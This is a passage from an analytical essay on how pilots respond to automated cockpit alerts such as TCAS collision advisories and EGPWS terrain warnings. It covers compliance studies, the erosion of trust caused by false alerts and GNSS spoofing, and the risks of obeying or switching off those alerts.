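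When a fast car was approaching from behind, soft protection at first reduced crashes only from 21 to 16 in 42 encounters, probably because drivers could push through the resistance. By the last week there were no crashes. Even hard protection allowed nine crashes in the blind-spot case in its first week, because drivers still controlled their own speed. There was no comparison group, so it is unclear how much of the later improvement came from training and how much from meeting the same hazards again. Either way, designers and trainers can partly change the chance that a driver responds well to a machine.

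Applying the model to a real system requires measuring how often operators ignore true alerts, how often they ignore false ones, how many false alerts come with each true one, and how much harm a wrong intervention does. It also requires knowing whether the operator can use an override in time. A usable override lowers c, because the operator can stop a wrong intervention, but it also brings back part of m, because the operator can stop a right one.

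## How often operators follow alerts

The break-even condition depends on m, the share of true alerts that operators ignore when they are free to choose. Researchers have mostly measured how often pilots follow all alerts, needed or not, because that is easier. EUROCONTROL's *TCAS RA not Followed* (2017) lists earlier estimates that pilots failed to follow between 1% and 35% of collision advisories, known as resolution advisories (RAs). The 1% estimate came from searching databases for key words, without analysing individual events. The 35% estimate came from 2011 data and counted any inappropriate vertical speed as a failure.

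### Radar evidence from Europe

In *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs, TCAS mode selection*, Michalski and Drozdowski (2022) analyzed a year of radar recordings from the busiest European airspace, covering more than nine million flight hours. An aircraft's transponder reports each advisory to the ground, so they could compare the advisory with the aircraft's response. Their main sample was 1,176 first advisories that lasted at least eight seconds. They could not assess 144 of these, which only required crews to avoid certain vertical speeds, because the radar messages did not include the limits.

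They judged the rest in two ways. Method A follows published airline guidance and checks whether the aircraft has reached the required vertical speed. They added method B after experts raised concerns that even a good pilot may need longer to reach that speed. Method B calculates the vertical speed a pilot could have reached by the time of the check, using the reaction time and acceleration assumed in TCAS.

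| Response to the first advisory | Method A, 8 seconds | Method A, 12 seconds | Method B, 8 seconds | Method B, 12 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Followed | 38% | 55% | 55% | 54% |
| Too weak | 24% | 17% | 31% | 28% |
| No response | No such category | No such category | 9% | 6% |
| Opposite direction | 34% | 17% | 1% | 1% |
| Excessive | 5% | 11% | 4% | 11% |

The 34% almost certainly overstates the share of pilots who make things worse. If an aircraft is climbing at 2,100 feet per minute when TCAS orders it to level off, and the pilot responds exactly as TCAS assumes, it is still climbing at about 650 feet per minute eight seconds later. Method A therefore does not count the order as followed. Michalski and Drozdowski examined the level-off orders that method A classed as opposite and found that most involved late responses by fast-moving aircraft. In one case the crew took more than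 20 seconds to comply and still passed the other aircraft with 952 feet to spare.

Method B accounts for what was physically possible, but even by this method only about half of pilots followed the order fully. The rate varied widely by type of order. Crews followed 63% of orders to level off, which most of them were about to do anyway, but only 30% of orders to climb and 34% of orders to descend. Crews in level flight did worst. Of the 38 that received an order to climb or descend, 24 had made no measurable response after eight seconds and only two had followed it fully.

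Most of the crews that did not respond were not simply slow. After eight seconds, 63 crews had not responded to an order to climb or descend. The advisory ended within the next four seconds for 22 of them. Of the other 41, only one had begun to comply after twelve seconds, and four were going the wrong way. If these pilots had been checking the order before obeying it, more of them should have started to comply by then.

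Radar gives only imprecise response times because it updates about every four seconds and its messages carry no time stamp. *What's going on up there?* (Drozdowski and Michalski, 2020), an article about the study's first edition, explains that a response measured at eight seconds may come up to 11 seconds after the advisory. Crews therefore often had more time than the table implies. Flight recorder data would settle the matter, but airlines seldom share it. The first edition counted 1,373 advisories. Removing duplicates and correcting calculations for the later edition hardly changed the method A results.

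Airline crews followed 59% of advisories by method B, compared with 40% for business aircraft. Airbus and Boeing crews showed no clear difference. A few crews could not have complied because they would never have received an advisory. In a two-week sample of about 122,000 airline flights, TCAS was out of service on 1.4%. On another 0.6%, it was in a mode that gives only traffic advisories. The researchers believe this was usually because the crew had selected the wrong setting.

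### Why other studies give different figures

EUROCONTROL and IATA surveyed pilots online, and 3,800 people responded. Pritchett and Hansman (1997), in *Pilot Non-Conformance to Alerting System Commands*, cite a 1993 questionnaire. Londner and Moss (2017), in *A Bayesian Network Model of Pilot Response to TCAS Resolution Advisories*, analysed US radar records of 80,955 encounters, mostly around large airports, in which the first order was to climb or descend. They also cite a smaller figure from a 2010 study of US radar data. Pritchett and Fleming (2013), in *Pilot compliance to TCAS resolution advisories*, measured compliance in simulated encounters.

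| Evidence | What counted as following | Share followed |
|---|---|---|
| 1993 questionnaire | Pilot did not report disobeying on purpose | 75% |
| 2010 US radar study | Aircraft moved the right way at a modest rate | 41% of climb orders, 59% of descend orders |
| Pritchett and Fleming, simulation | Full compliance throughout the run | 68% of runs |
| Londner and Moss, US radar | At least 400 feet per minute in the right direction within 15 seconds | 56% |
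| EUROCONTROL survey, 2017 | Pilot recalled following precisely | About 89% |
| Michalski and Drozdowski, method B | Vertical speed a standard pilot could reach in eight seconds | 55% |

In the survey, 14.7% of the pilots who had received a resolution advisory (RA) in the previous five years recalled at least one that they could not follow or did not follow precisely. Because some of those pilots had received several advisories, EUROCONTROL estimated that crews had failed to follow about 11% of advisories. The 14.7% figure is often misreported as a share of advisories. EUROCONTROL's own poster about the survey, *TCAS RA not followed*, gives "15% of RAs not followed".

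The survey's 11% is still far below the radar figures, mainly because pilots reported fewer weak responses. The crew made no manoeuvre in about 46% of the cases that pilots described, and climbed or descended too slowly in 35%. Pilots therefore reported doing nothing in about 5% of all advisories and too little in about 4%. Radar in Europe showed no response in 9% and a weak response in 31%. The two samples differ, but the comparison suggests that pilots remember ignoring an advisory much better than responding too weakly to one. Many may never learn that their response was too weak. The survey also depended on pilots admitting that they had broken the rules, and more than a quarter of those who admitted a breach did not say how many there had been.

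A strict definition of compliance can make good flying look poor. In Pritchett and Fleming's study, pilots complied fully in only 68% of runs, but they complied for an average of 96.6% of the advisory's duration. If that average includes all runs, pilots in the remaining 32% were out of compliance for only about a tenth of the time.

Different definitions of compliance also explain much of the gap between Europe and the United States. Londner and Moss required only 400 feet per minute, about a quarter of the rate that a climb or descend order requires. By that standard, American crews followed 56% of such orders, or 62% when approaches to parallel runways are excluded. By method B, European crews fully followed only 31%, but the figure rises to 73% if weak and excessive responses are included. Crews in the two regions may therefore respond fairly similarly.

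Parallel approaches made up almost a third of the American encounters. Two aircraft landing side by side can set off TCAS even when both are where they should be, and a crew that obeys an order to climb has to abandon its landing. Crews' responses also depended heavily on whether the order went against the aircraft's current motion. When it did, 47% of crews responded if they were not on a parallel approach, compared with only 7% if they were.

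### Terrain warnings

Most measurements of how pilots respond to terrain warnings come from Honeywell, which makes the equipment. Its EGPWS stores data from 20 seconds before each alert to ten seconds after it. Yasuo Ishihara found from these recordings that pilots most often react in two seconds. The Flight Safety Foundation noted that a response counted only if it began within the ten seconds after the alert. The recordings therefore capture prompt responses well, but a pilot who responded after 12 seconds looks the same in them as one who never did. Pilots responded most often to wind shear alerts, followed by alerts for flying too low with the wheels or flaps up.

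Don Bateman's chart of response times to look-ahead alerts, published in AeroSafety World, has a category for delays of more than 15 seconds, which he considered a sign that something was wrong. His data also suggest that pilots take alerts more seriously when they can't attribute them to a landing. Their recoveries 35 to 45 nautical miles from an airport ranged from just over 0.3 g to more than 0.8 g, compared with about 0.25 g near one.

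IATA's *Performance assessment of pilot response to Enhanced Ground Proximity Warning System (EGPWS)* (2019) offers airlines guidance on measuring how their own crews respond, but it relies on Honeywell's data and analysis, which IATA did not independently verify. Airlines can see in their own flight recordings how often crews respond late or not at all, but the public evidence consists largely of accidents.

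On 10 April 2010, a Polish Air Force Tu-154M carrying President Lech Kaczyński tried to land in fog at Smolensk. The terrain database did not include the airfield, so the warning system could not recognise the descent as a landing. The crew therefore had reason to expect terrain alerts even on a safe approach. But they descended below the minimum height without seeing the ground, continued after "Pull up" sounded, and tried to climb only seconds before the aircraft hit trees. All 96 people on board died.

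On 9 May 2012, a Sukhoi Superjet 100 on a demonstration flight from Jakarta flew into Mount Salak in cloud, killing all 45 people on board. Indonesian investigators found that the first terrain warning came 38 seconds before impact. The captain, who had been talking to a potential customer's representative in the cockpit, assumed the terrain database was at fault and switched the warning system off. A simulation showed that the crew could have avoided the mountain by starting to climb as late as 24 seconds after the first warning.

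The crew at Mount Salak had more time than most. The captain considered the warning and rejected it, whereas the crews at Kuala Lumpur, Bahrain and Sochi did not act on theirs. He attributed the warning to a database error, which was plausible because databases do contain errors, but he could not see the mountain and had no way to test his explanation. These accidents do not show how common such decisions are, because crews that reject a false warning land safely and attract little attention.

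### The reasons pilots give

In the EUROCONTROL survey, 131 pilots explained why they had not followed a collision advisory. The most common reason, given by 45%, was that they could see the other aircraft or were avoiding it by sight. Another 15% said the advisory had ended before they could respond, and 11% were too close to the ground. Only 5% said they did not trust the system, and 4% were following a controller's contradictory instruction, as the Tupolev's crew did at Überlingen.

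EUROCONTROL judged that 38% of the refusals might be legitimate. These included cases in which obeying would have endangered the aircraft, the advisory was too brief or appeared to be false, or the aircraft were approaching parallel runways. In 73% of the remaining cases, crews refused because they could see the other aircraft. American crews have more room to refuse for that reason, because the 2013 FAA guidance that Londner and Moss cite keeps an exception for traffic definitely in sight.

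EUROCONTROL describes a business jet crew that misjudged an aircraft it could see. The jet was descending to land when TCAS issued a climb instruction because of a small Cessna ahead. The crew had seen the Cessna but had not realised that it was descending too, so they kept descending. Thirteen seconds later TCAS reversed the instruction, and the two aircraft passed at the same height, 0.2 nautical miles apart. Following the first instruction would have separated them vertically by more than 250 feet.

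Pilots' explanations fit low-altitude encounters best. In the survey, 46% of the advisories that crews did not follow came below 3,000 feet, compared with 13% of those they followed. But in the European radar data, crews above 29,000 feet had reached the required vertical speed after eight seconds in only 11 of 68 climb and descend orders. Aircraft close on each other faster at that height, and crews are less likely to see each other in time. Crews who fell short of the required speed were probably responding slowly or gently more often than they were deliberately refusing.

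Pritchett and Hansman describe three beliefs that lead pilots to check a command before obeying it: that the system could fail, that it lacks information they have, or that their own judgement is better. The first belief is hard to correct with experience, because few pilots see the system work often enough to learn to trust it. Drozdowski and Michalski found one advisory for every 6,567 flight hours, so a pilot who flies 800 hours a year receives one about every eight years. Pritchett and Hansman also point out that compliance figures understate how often pilots check commands, because a pilot who checks a command, agrees with it and obeys counts as compliant.

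### What improves compliance

Training seems to help, although the evidence is limited. Pritchett and Fleming reported that their training programme was effective, while changes to the traffic display had no significant effect. Automatic responses to advisories increased the number of fully compliant runs, but they greatly reduced the share of time in compliance when the advisory was to climb through the other aircraft's altitude.

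The survey suggests that surprise is useful in training. Of the pilots describing an advisory they had followed, 46% said their instructors warned them before a simulator exercise that it would include one, compared with 58% of those describing an advisory they had not followed. Pilots who know an advisory is coming can practise the manoeuvre but not the decision to start it. This is only a correlation, though, and airlines that give unannounced exercises may also train better in other ways.

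Pilots get the least practice with the hardest orders. Only about 30% had trained for an order that takes them through the other aircraft's altitude, and none reported training for a reversal. A good response matters most when TCAS has to strengthen or reverse its first order. Michalski and Drozdowski could assess only about 30 such cases in the European radar data, and crews failed to respond correctly in more than half of them.

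Earlier notice made surprisingly little difference to whether pilots followed an order. Of the pilots who followed an order, 80% had received a traffic advisory first, compared with 76% of those who did not. Billings had hoped that these advisories would prepare pilots for orders they would have no time to judge.

Clearer wording probably helped. "Adjust vertical speed, adjust" made up as much as two thirds of all advisories before "Level off, level off" replaced it, and pilots sometimes climbed or descended faster instead of more slowly. Using method B, Michalski and Drozdowski found only one response in the opposite direction among 759 orders to level off. They had no comparable measurement for the old wording, so the size of the improvement is unknown.

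Pritchett and Hansman tried to make an alerting system's commands easier to believe. In an earlier simulator study of parallel approaches, participants had deviated from the commands of a modified TCAS in 40% of approaches, and the aircraft lost separation more often as a result. The researchers suspected that participants judged danger by a simpler test than the system did. Participants seemed to react when the other aircraft entered the zone between the two approach paths, whereas a more sophisticated alerting system would also account for where that aircraft was heading.

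In the new experiment, 12 people each flew 36 simulated approaches. The traffic display showed the zone, the more sophisticated criterion or neither. Alerts were based on one of these two criteria or were absent. Participants did not have to follow the alerts. Without alerts, they reacted closer to when the displayed criterion would have triggered one. The researchers concluded that a display should show the same criterion that triggers the alert, so the pilot can quickly see why it sounded.

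The results only partly support this. People reacted closer in time to the zone-based alerts when the display showed either criterion, including the one that did not match. For the more sophisticated alerts, people reacted fastest with the matching display, but the effect was not statistically significant. None of the 12 participants was an airline pilot, and three had never flown. The approach also needs a criterion simple enough to draw, which may be difficult for ACAS Xa because it uses a precomputed table.

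Pritchett and Hansman considered requiring pilots to obey alerts, but thought this would turn the pilot into an "un-informed control actuator" that was slower than a machine. Bainbridge had already made much the same criticism of having operators merely carry out a computer's instructions. Informing pilots better instead lets them use their judgement when an alert is wrong, but it also leaves them free to reject correct alerts.

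### Whether ignoring an alert is dangerous

Many of the advisories that pilots ignore are harmless to ignore. Londner and Moss cite a study of American radar data in which 51% of advisories came when the aircraft were safely separated by 500 feet vertically, and another finding that 12% came on approaches to parallel runways. A crew that stays on its path in such a case may be just as safe, though it breaks a rule in many countries.

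For the same reason, an overall compliance rate reveals very little about m. If O is again the odds that an alert is true and n is the share of false alerts that operators ignore, they ignore this share of all alerts:

(O × m + n) / (O + 1)

Suppose there are 20 false alerts for every true one, as in the earlier invented example, and pilots ignore 45% of all alerts. Then n, the share of false alerts they ignore, must lie between 0.42 and 0.47, but m, the share of true alerts they ignore, could be anything from zero to one. We therefore can't tell from the overall rate how often pilots ignore true alerts.

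There is less evidence about the dangerous cases, but it suggests that crews who do not respond to an order to climb or descend pass closer to the other aircraft. Michalski and Drozdowski studied encounters in which aircraft passed within one nautical mile horizontally and 1,000 feet vertically. By method B, the seven crews that followed such an order passed the other aircraft at an average vertical distance of about 460 feet. The 26 that did not respond averaged about 280 feet, and one of them passed within 24 feet. These samples are tiny. The selection also leaves out any crew that obeyed and passed more than 1,000 feet above or below the other aircraft, so it may understate the benefit of obeying. Level-off orders showed no such pattern, and the researchers say their study cannot show directly how much safety is lost when crews do not comply.

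EUROCONTROL had chosen the subject because of a review of 90 serious losses of separation between aircraft in cruise, climb or descent away from airports. In two of the seven most severe, a crew did not follow an advisory, and only luck prevented a collision. Two cases are too few to estimate a rate, but they show that crews sometimes do not follow advisories they need.

Londner and Moss simulated nearly four million encounters to test how pilots' responses affect the risk of a near collision. Most of the encounters were far more dangerous than those that usually set off TCAS. In one version, every crew that received an order to climb or descend had a 66% chance of responding. In another, the chance averaged 66% but varied with the circumstances, as it did in the radar data. The estimated risk was higher in the second version because pilots were less likely to respond in the encounters where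 responding would have helped most.

TCAS chooses between a climb and a descent on the assumption that the pilot will fly either one equally well. Londner and Moss suggest that a system that accounted for how pilots behave might sometimes choose the order that would be slightly worse under that assumption, because pilots are more likely to follow it.

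## False alerts and what they do to obedience

A pilot who ignores "Pull up" may have learned to do so from earlier false or nuisance alerts. A false alert occurs when there is no hazard, for example because the system has the wrong position for the aircraft. A nuisance alert meets the system's criteria but is of no use to the crew, as when the aircraft crosses a ridge that both pilots can see. Manufacturers often count the two together as unwanted warnings.

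### Why most warnings are false

As in the earlier example with 20 false alerts for every true one, a rare danger makes most alerts false even when the detector is accurate. Let p be the share of flights that are heading for the ground, h the share of those flights on which the system warns, and f the share of safe flights on which it also warns. The probability that a warning is true is then

p × h / (p × h + (1 − p) × f)

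Suppose one flight in a million would hit the ground unless the crew were warned, and the warning system catches 99% of these flights. If it also gives false warnings on 30 safe flights in a million, only about one warning in 31 is true, even though the system stays silent on 99.997% of safe flights. Catching every dangerous flight would hardly change that proportion. To raise it much, designers have to reduce false warnings, and even with only one false warning per million flights, about half of all warnings would be false.

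Obeying can still be right at such odds, because the break-even condition also depends on how much worse an accident is than a needless climb. But the calculation assumes that crews keep obeying after a long run of false warnings.

### Whether people stop responding

In laboratory studies, many people respond to alarms about as often as the alarms are right. In *Human Probability Matching Behaviour in Response to Alarms of Varying Reliability* (Bliss, Gilson and Deaton, 1995), alarms interrupted participants during a demanding task, and 25%, 50% or 75% of the alarms were true. About nine in ten participants roughly matched their response rate to the share of true alarms. The others tended to respond to all of the alarms or none.

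Matching the response rate to the share of alarms that are true is a poor strategy for someone who can't tell true alarms from false ones. If a quarter of alarms are true and people respond to a quarter at random, they miss three quarters of the real problems and still waste effort on a quarter of the false alarms. When missing a real problem would do great harm, they would do better to respond every time, as a duty to obey requires.

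False alarms also slow people down. In *System Operator Response to Warnings of Danger*, Getty, Swets, Pickett and colleagues (1995) found that participants responded more slowly when a smaller share of warnings were true. This fits the hesitation Boeing saw in the early years of GPWS.

The best evidence against a simple "cry wolf" effect comes from air traffic control. Controllers' computers alert them when two aircraft seem likely to come too close. Wickens, Rice, Keller and colleagues (2009), in *False Alerts in Air Traffic Control Conflict Alerting System*, examined 495 of these alerts and judged 45% false, with a range from 28% to 58%. Controllers at the centres with more false alerts left more alerts unanswered, but the researchers found no sign that these controllers missed true alerts or responded more slowly. Controllers had often changed an aircraft's path before the alert came.

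Controllers ignored more false alerts without ignoring more true ones, so in the break-even condition n had risen but m had not. They could do this because they were already watching both aircraft on radar and could usually see whether there was a conflict. A pilot in daylight can usually check for terrain by looking, but a pilot in cloud can't, so the result offers little reassurance about terrain warnings in cloud, where they matter most.

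People's response to a false alarm also seems to depend on whether they can see why it sounded. In a driving-simulator study, *The Influence of Distraction and Driving Context on Driver Response to Imperfect Collision Warning Systems* (2007), Lees and Lee found that alarms with no apparent cause reduced drivers' trust and compliance, while unnecessary but understandable alarms increased both. If pilots react similarly, a nuisance warning above a visible ridge may do little harm, or even reassure the crew that the system works, but a "Pull up" with no ground nearby would be much more damaging.

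### A hundredfold improvement

Don Bateman told an audience in Seoul that frequent false warnings "seriously impair pilot response", and his team at Honeywell spent years reducing them. AeroSafety World published his figures for unwanted EGPWS warnings and rates for other alerts.

| Alert | Number per 1,000 flights |
|---|---|
| Unwanted EGPWS warnings, 1996 | 3.10 |
| Unwanted EGPWS warnings, 1998 | 1.17 |
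| Unwanted EGPWS warnings, 2000 | 0.69 |
| Unwanted EGPWS warnings, 2003 | 0.03 |
| Collision advisories, North America | 8 |
| Collision advisories, Europe | 0.8 |
| Engine fire warnings | 0.04 |

The 2003 figure assumes an aircraft with satellite navigation and the latest software and terrain database, so the average airliner that year probably did worse. Even the 1996 rate was much lower than the one approach in ten that Boeing reported for the early GPWS.

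At the 1996 rate, a pilot who makes 400 flights a year for 30 years would hear about 37 unwanted warnings. At the 2003 rate, about 70% of such pilots would never hear one. Most of the remaining warnings might still be false, as in the calculation above, but few pilots would hear enough of them to form a habit of ignoring them, so a rule of immediate obedience is much easier to sustain.

Bateman thought that a good rate for a cockpit warning was around 0.04 per 1,000 flights, the same as for engine fires. Collision advisories never became that rare. They were 20 times as frequent in Europe and 200 times as frequent in North America. These figures include necessary advisories, but eight in every 1,000 North American flights were surely not about to collide.

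Bateman said he did not know why North America had so many. Part of the reason is probably that many American advisories involve aircraft that are safely separated vertically or approaching parallel runways. These are nuisance alerts, because the situations are ordinary but meet the system's criteria.

Bateman expected to cut unwanted advisories at least tenfold by using ADS-B, a system in which aircraft broadcast their own position. ADS-B gets that position entirely from satellite navigation, which the best EGPWS figures also depended on. The plan to make both kinds of alert more believable therefore relied on weak satellite signals that anyone with a suitable transmitter can disrupt.

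### "Pull up" at cruising height

Jamming drowns out satellite signals, while spoofing replaces them with false ones that the aircraft's receiver may accept. Most of the interference comes from armed forces trying to stop drones and missiles, and it affects airliners flying through the same area. In March 2024 an American Airlines captain, Dan Carey, heard the warning "Pull up" in a Boeing 777 over Pakistan at 32,000 feet, higher than any mountain on Earth. Carey told the Wall Street Journal that the warning was "concerning, but it wasn't startling", because the aircraft was at cruising altitude (Tong and Churchill, 2024).

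OPSGROUP's *Report of the 2024 GPS Spoofing Workgroup* (2024) gives the most detailed account of such warnings. OPSGROUP is an association of people who work in international flight operations, and its six-week project involved 950 pilots, controllers, engineers and officials. According to the report, the look-ahead part of EGPWS can fall back on inertial navigation for its horizontal position but takes its height from the satellite receiver. If the receiver supplies a false height, the computer can calculate that a high-flying aircraft is close to the ground. The older modes, which use the radio altimeter, are unaffected.

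The receiver or the warning computer can keep false data after the aircraft has left the area of interference. OPSGROUP's *GPS Spoofing Risk changes, grows* (2024) reports that false alerts are routine and sometimes occur hours after the interference. A crew may therefore hear one on approach to an airport in a country with no interference. Some warnings continue from cruising altitude to landing, and the crew can't silence them.

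Spoofing affected about 200 flights a day in early 2024 and 41,000 flights in the month to 15 August. Nobody has published a worldwide rate of false terrain warnings to compare with Bateman's, but one air traffic control centre gave the workgroup its figures for January to July 2024. Its controllers filed 595 reports of spoofing and about 6% as many reports (36) of terrain warnings that the centre attributed to spoofing. If the same ratio applied to all 41,000 flights, spoofing would have caused roughly 2,500 false warnings that month. Across some three million airline flights worldwide, that is about 0.8 per 1,000, slightly worse than the rate for 2000.

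That estimate is very rough. One centre may be unusual, and its controllers would not have heard about warnings that sounded hours later somewhere else. The problem is also uneven, which a worldwide average doesn't show. Most crews still never hear a false warning, but on spoofed flights the same 6% would mean 60 per 1,000, not far from the rate of one in ten approaches at which an earlier generation of pilots learned to hesitate.

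The workgroup reports that crews have again grown suspicious of warnings and react to them late. It fears that they will also take genuine radio altimeter warnings less seriously. About 70% of the 1,997 flight crew who answered its survey rated their concern about spoofing's effect on safety as very high or extreme, though people who volunteer for such a survey are probably more worried than most. The laboratory results and the history of GPWS make late reactions plausible, but the workgroup relied on reports and opinions, and nobody has measured the delay.

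### When obeying is the mistake

Obeying a false warning can be dangerous, because the escape manoeuvre suits an aircraft near the ground. At cruising height an airliner has little spare thrust and flies fairly close to its stalling speed, so it loses speed quickly in a steep climb. Some crews told the workgroup that their speed had fallen rapidly into the red band on the display. Passengers and cabin crew may also be out of their seats when the pilot pulls up.

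A sudden climb also endangers other aircraft. Controllers keep the airspace clear where they expect crews to abandon a landing, but a false warning can prompt a crew to climb from almost anywhere. TCAS is less useful than usual in these cases because it does not issue its own orders while a terrain warning is active. The control centre that supplied figures counted eight climbs that crews had not coordinated with controllers. Even if terrain warnings caused all eight, fewer than a quarter of the 36 reported warnings led to such a climb. Many of the other crews presumably recognised the warning as false, or climbed only after telling the controller.

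*GNSS Jamming/Spoofing and Continued Operational Safety*, an FAA presentation by Clausnitzer and Alexander (2024), describes the choice that spoofing forces on pilots. Pilots learn to trust their instruments and follow standard procedures. When spoofing sets off repeated warnings, they must either ignore the warnings, which breaks the rule at least at night or in cloud, or carry out the mandatory manoeuvre, which may mean climbing repeatedly for no reason.

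### Switching off the look-ahead alerts

As a compromise, many airlines and crews decide in advance how to handle alerts. The GPS Spoofing Workgroup's crew guidance (2024) recommends switching off the look-ahead alerts at cruising altitude if company procedures allow it. Before descending, crews agree how to respond to each type of warning. They must still follow every warning from the older modes immediately, because spoofing does not affect those modes.

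Inhibiting the alerts at 32,000 feet is an easy exception to defend, because it removes warnings that are certain to be false and gives up almost no protection. The pressure altimeter, which does not depend on satellites, shows the crew that they are above all terrain, and they can check this calmly before any warning sounds.

Switching off the alerts becomes harder to defend as the aircraft descends. A crew that forgets to turn them back on will approach the airport without the part of EGPWS that can detect a mountain ahead. The guidance therefore tells crews to set a reminder tied to a place on the route rather than a time, since spoofing can also change the aircraft's clock. If the system still holds false data, turning it back on brings back the false warnings, while leaving it off means relying on the older modes, which give much less notice. The captain at Mount Salak switched his system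 off because he thought its database was wrong. A crew that has just flown through a spoofing area has much better reason to distrust the system, but could be just as mistaken about a particular warning.

The advice to respond differently to different warnings is also hard to reconcile with IATA's instruction not to delay for diagnosis. Both the old and the new modes use the callout "Pull up", so a crew has to notice whether "Terrain, terrain" came first in the same message, or what the display shows, and remember which source that implies. Rehearsing this helps, but the pilot still has to do some of the sorting that the drill was meant to eliminate.

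According to the workgroup, many pilots wrongly believe that deselecting satellite navigation as an input to the flight management system protects EGPWS. The receiver still feeds its data to the warning computer. The workgroup also found that company memos on the subject are often incomplete and that some crews have made up their own procedures.

### The position in 2026

Interference with satellite navigation (GNSS) has continued. IATA's *GNSS Radio Frequency Interference Safety Risk Assessment* (2026) reports that airliners in its data programme lost their satellite signal 28.1 times per 1,000 flights in 2021, 56.1 times in 2024 and a provisional 57.1 times in 2025, so the steep growth may have ended at a high level. These figures measure lost signals; the rate of false warnings is still missing. IATA lists false and missing "Pull up" calls among the ways interference could lead to a crash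 into terrain, and has proposed analysing EGPWS activations linked to interference, which would supply that rate.

Hunt reported in *How electronic warfare is sowing confusion in cockpits* (CNN, spring 2026) that satellite navigation interference was affecting around 900 flights a day. Ron Hay, president of the international pilots' federation, told CNN that false warnings were becoming normal and that this was "the true danger", though he did not think passengers needed to worry. Benoit Figuet, whose company tracks the interference, called the risk manageable. The FAA's guide for pilots, first published in December 2025 and since updated, warns that trust in cockpit systems can be hard to regain. The extract from it in the RNT Foundation's *Updated GNSS Interference Resource Guide* (2026) lists delayed or inaccurate responses to alerts among the possible effects on pilots.

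Much of the American debate in 2026 has been about a crash in New Mexico. Shortly after midnight on 14 May, a King Air air ambulance flying from Roswell to Ruidoso hit a ridge in the Capitan Mountains, killing both pilots and two flight nurses. In September, Aviation Week's podcast *GPS Spoofing And Jamming* cited the crash in a harsh assessment of US regulators. *GPS jamming active when King Air struck mountain*, from AOPA, the American association of private pilots and aircraft owners, said it was apparently the first fatal accident in which interference with satellite navigation was a factor.

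Investigators have established less than that. According to the NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Preliminary Report* (2026), the US military was jamming satellite signals in the area, as a published notice had warned. The crew told the controller that they had lost satellite navigation and asked for a heading. The controller gave them one and had the jamming stopped. The crew then reported that they could see Ruidoso, and the controller cleared them to approach by sight. At about 12:10 a.m. a supervisor told the military that it could resume jamming. Five minutes later, under a clear but moonless sky, the aircraft hit the ridge between it and the airport.

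The NTSB has not named a cause, and the final report is due in 2027 (Funk, 2026, *Military jamming disrupted a medical plane's GPS system before it crashed*). John Cox, a retired airline pilot, told Funk that losing satellite navigation should not lead to losing an aircraft, so other factors had to be involved. Nobody has reported spoofing or a false warning on this flight, and investigators have not said whether any terrain warning sounded, so the crash is not evidence that false alerts had taught this crew to ignore a true one. It may turn out to illustrate a different risk, that jamming can remove a warning the crew needs.

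In December 2024 the crew of an Azerbaijan Airlines flight lost satellite navigation and reported "Pull up" warnings near Grozny, in Russia, where they failed twice to land in fog. Russian air defence missiles exploded near the aircraft before it crashed in Kazakhstan, killing at least 38 people. Figuet told CNN that interference had kept the crew from landing at Grozny but was not the primary cause of the crash.

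### Alerts that other people set off

On the morning of 1 March 2025, several crews approaching Reagan National Airport in Washington received TCAS collision alerts about aircraft that did not exist, and some broke off their landings. A month earlier, an airliner and an army helicopter had collided near the same airport, killing 67 people, so crews there were unlikely to take a collision alert lightly. At a Senate hearing later in March, Senator Ted Cruz said that the Secret Service and the Navy had been testing anti-drone equipment nearby, although the FAA had warned them that it could interfere with TCAS.

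These crews had no exception they could use. The American one requires the traffic to be definitely in sight, and there was no aircraft to see. Seeing nothing outside did not prove the alert false, because pilots often fail to spot real traffic. The only sensible response was to obey, so the people running the tests directed airliners away from a runway, apparently without meaning to.

An attacker could cause false alerts deliberately. Smith, Strohmeier, Harman and colleagues (2020), in *A View from the Cockpit*, had 30 Airbus A320-qualified pilots fly simulator scenarios in which an attacker interfered with TCAS, the GPWS or the radio beam that guides an aircraft to the runway. All three attacks caused significant disruption, leading pilots to fly avoidance manoeuvres, abandon approaches or divert to other airports. The attacks also increased pilots' workload and made them distrust the affected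 system. In 38% of cases, pilots switched the attacked safety system off entirely. Afterwards, 28 of the 30 pilots thought specific training for such attacks could be valuable.

The attacker gains whether pilots obey a false alert and go where the attacker sends them, or switch the system off and lose its protection against real terrain and traffic. Switching off is a reasonable reaction to a system that keeps giving senseless orders, so it would be unfair to treat the 38% as simple disobedience. However, switching off in a simulator carries no real risk, and pilots might hesitate longer in an aircraft.

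Deliberately triggered false alerts are a more serious problem for a duty to obey than ordinary false alerts. The case for the duty assumes that nobody triggers alerts to deceive crews, so errors occur more or less at random and regulators can use past records to weigh the likely harm in advance. An attacker can choose the moment when obeying does most harm, which regulators can learn little about from past records. The attacker also gains more control over the aircraft as crews obey more reliably.

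Allowing exceptions is the obvious defence against false alerts, but each exception gives crews practice in deciding that a warning does not apply to them. Some exceptions do this much less than others. A crew that inhibits look-ahead alerts while flying higher than all terrain makes its decision before any warning, using an instrument that the interference does not affect. Letting crews ignore any warning they believe was caused by spoofing would be far more dangerous. Crews could use that exception at low altitude and in cloud, when they are least able to test their belief, and a lost crew could dismiss a warning about a real mountain.

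No rule works well for a case that falls between these. A crew that has flown through spoofing hears "Pull up" on approach in cloud, obeys, climbs away, tries again and hears it again. The workgroup's guidance advises crews to plan for a second warning of this kind, but it cannot specify the right response. The crew can ask the controller to check their position by radar, use a landing aid on the ground or divert to an airport with better weather, all of which take fuel. When fuel runs low, they will have to land even if the warning sounds again.

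Better equipment would spare crews many of these false alerts. In 2014 the FAA suggested that manufacturers cross-check satellite positions against independent sources. Ramsey Faragher, head of the Royal Institute of Navigation in London, told CNN in 2026 that software could reject large jumps in position and time, that warning systems should not retain false data, and that crews should be able to isolate the satellite receiver from everything else. He was disappointed that manufacturers had not yet fixed some of these problems. GAO's *Air Travel Communications Threatened by Spoofing and Jamming Concerns*, a November 2026 article from Congress's audit office, says that the FAA does not continuously monitor for interference and can investigate only after someone reports a problem. FAA officials blamed their budget.

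## When an automatic intervention is wrong

A crew that recognises a false "Pull up" alert can leave the controls alone. If a computer moves the controls in response to false data, the crew has to notice what it is doing, stop it and then undo the result. The worst airline examples are the two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, which killed 346 people. Both crews had switches that could stop the automation. The first crew never used them, and the second used them when the aircraft was already badly out of trim.

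### A small correction that could repeat

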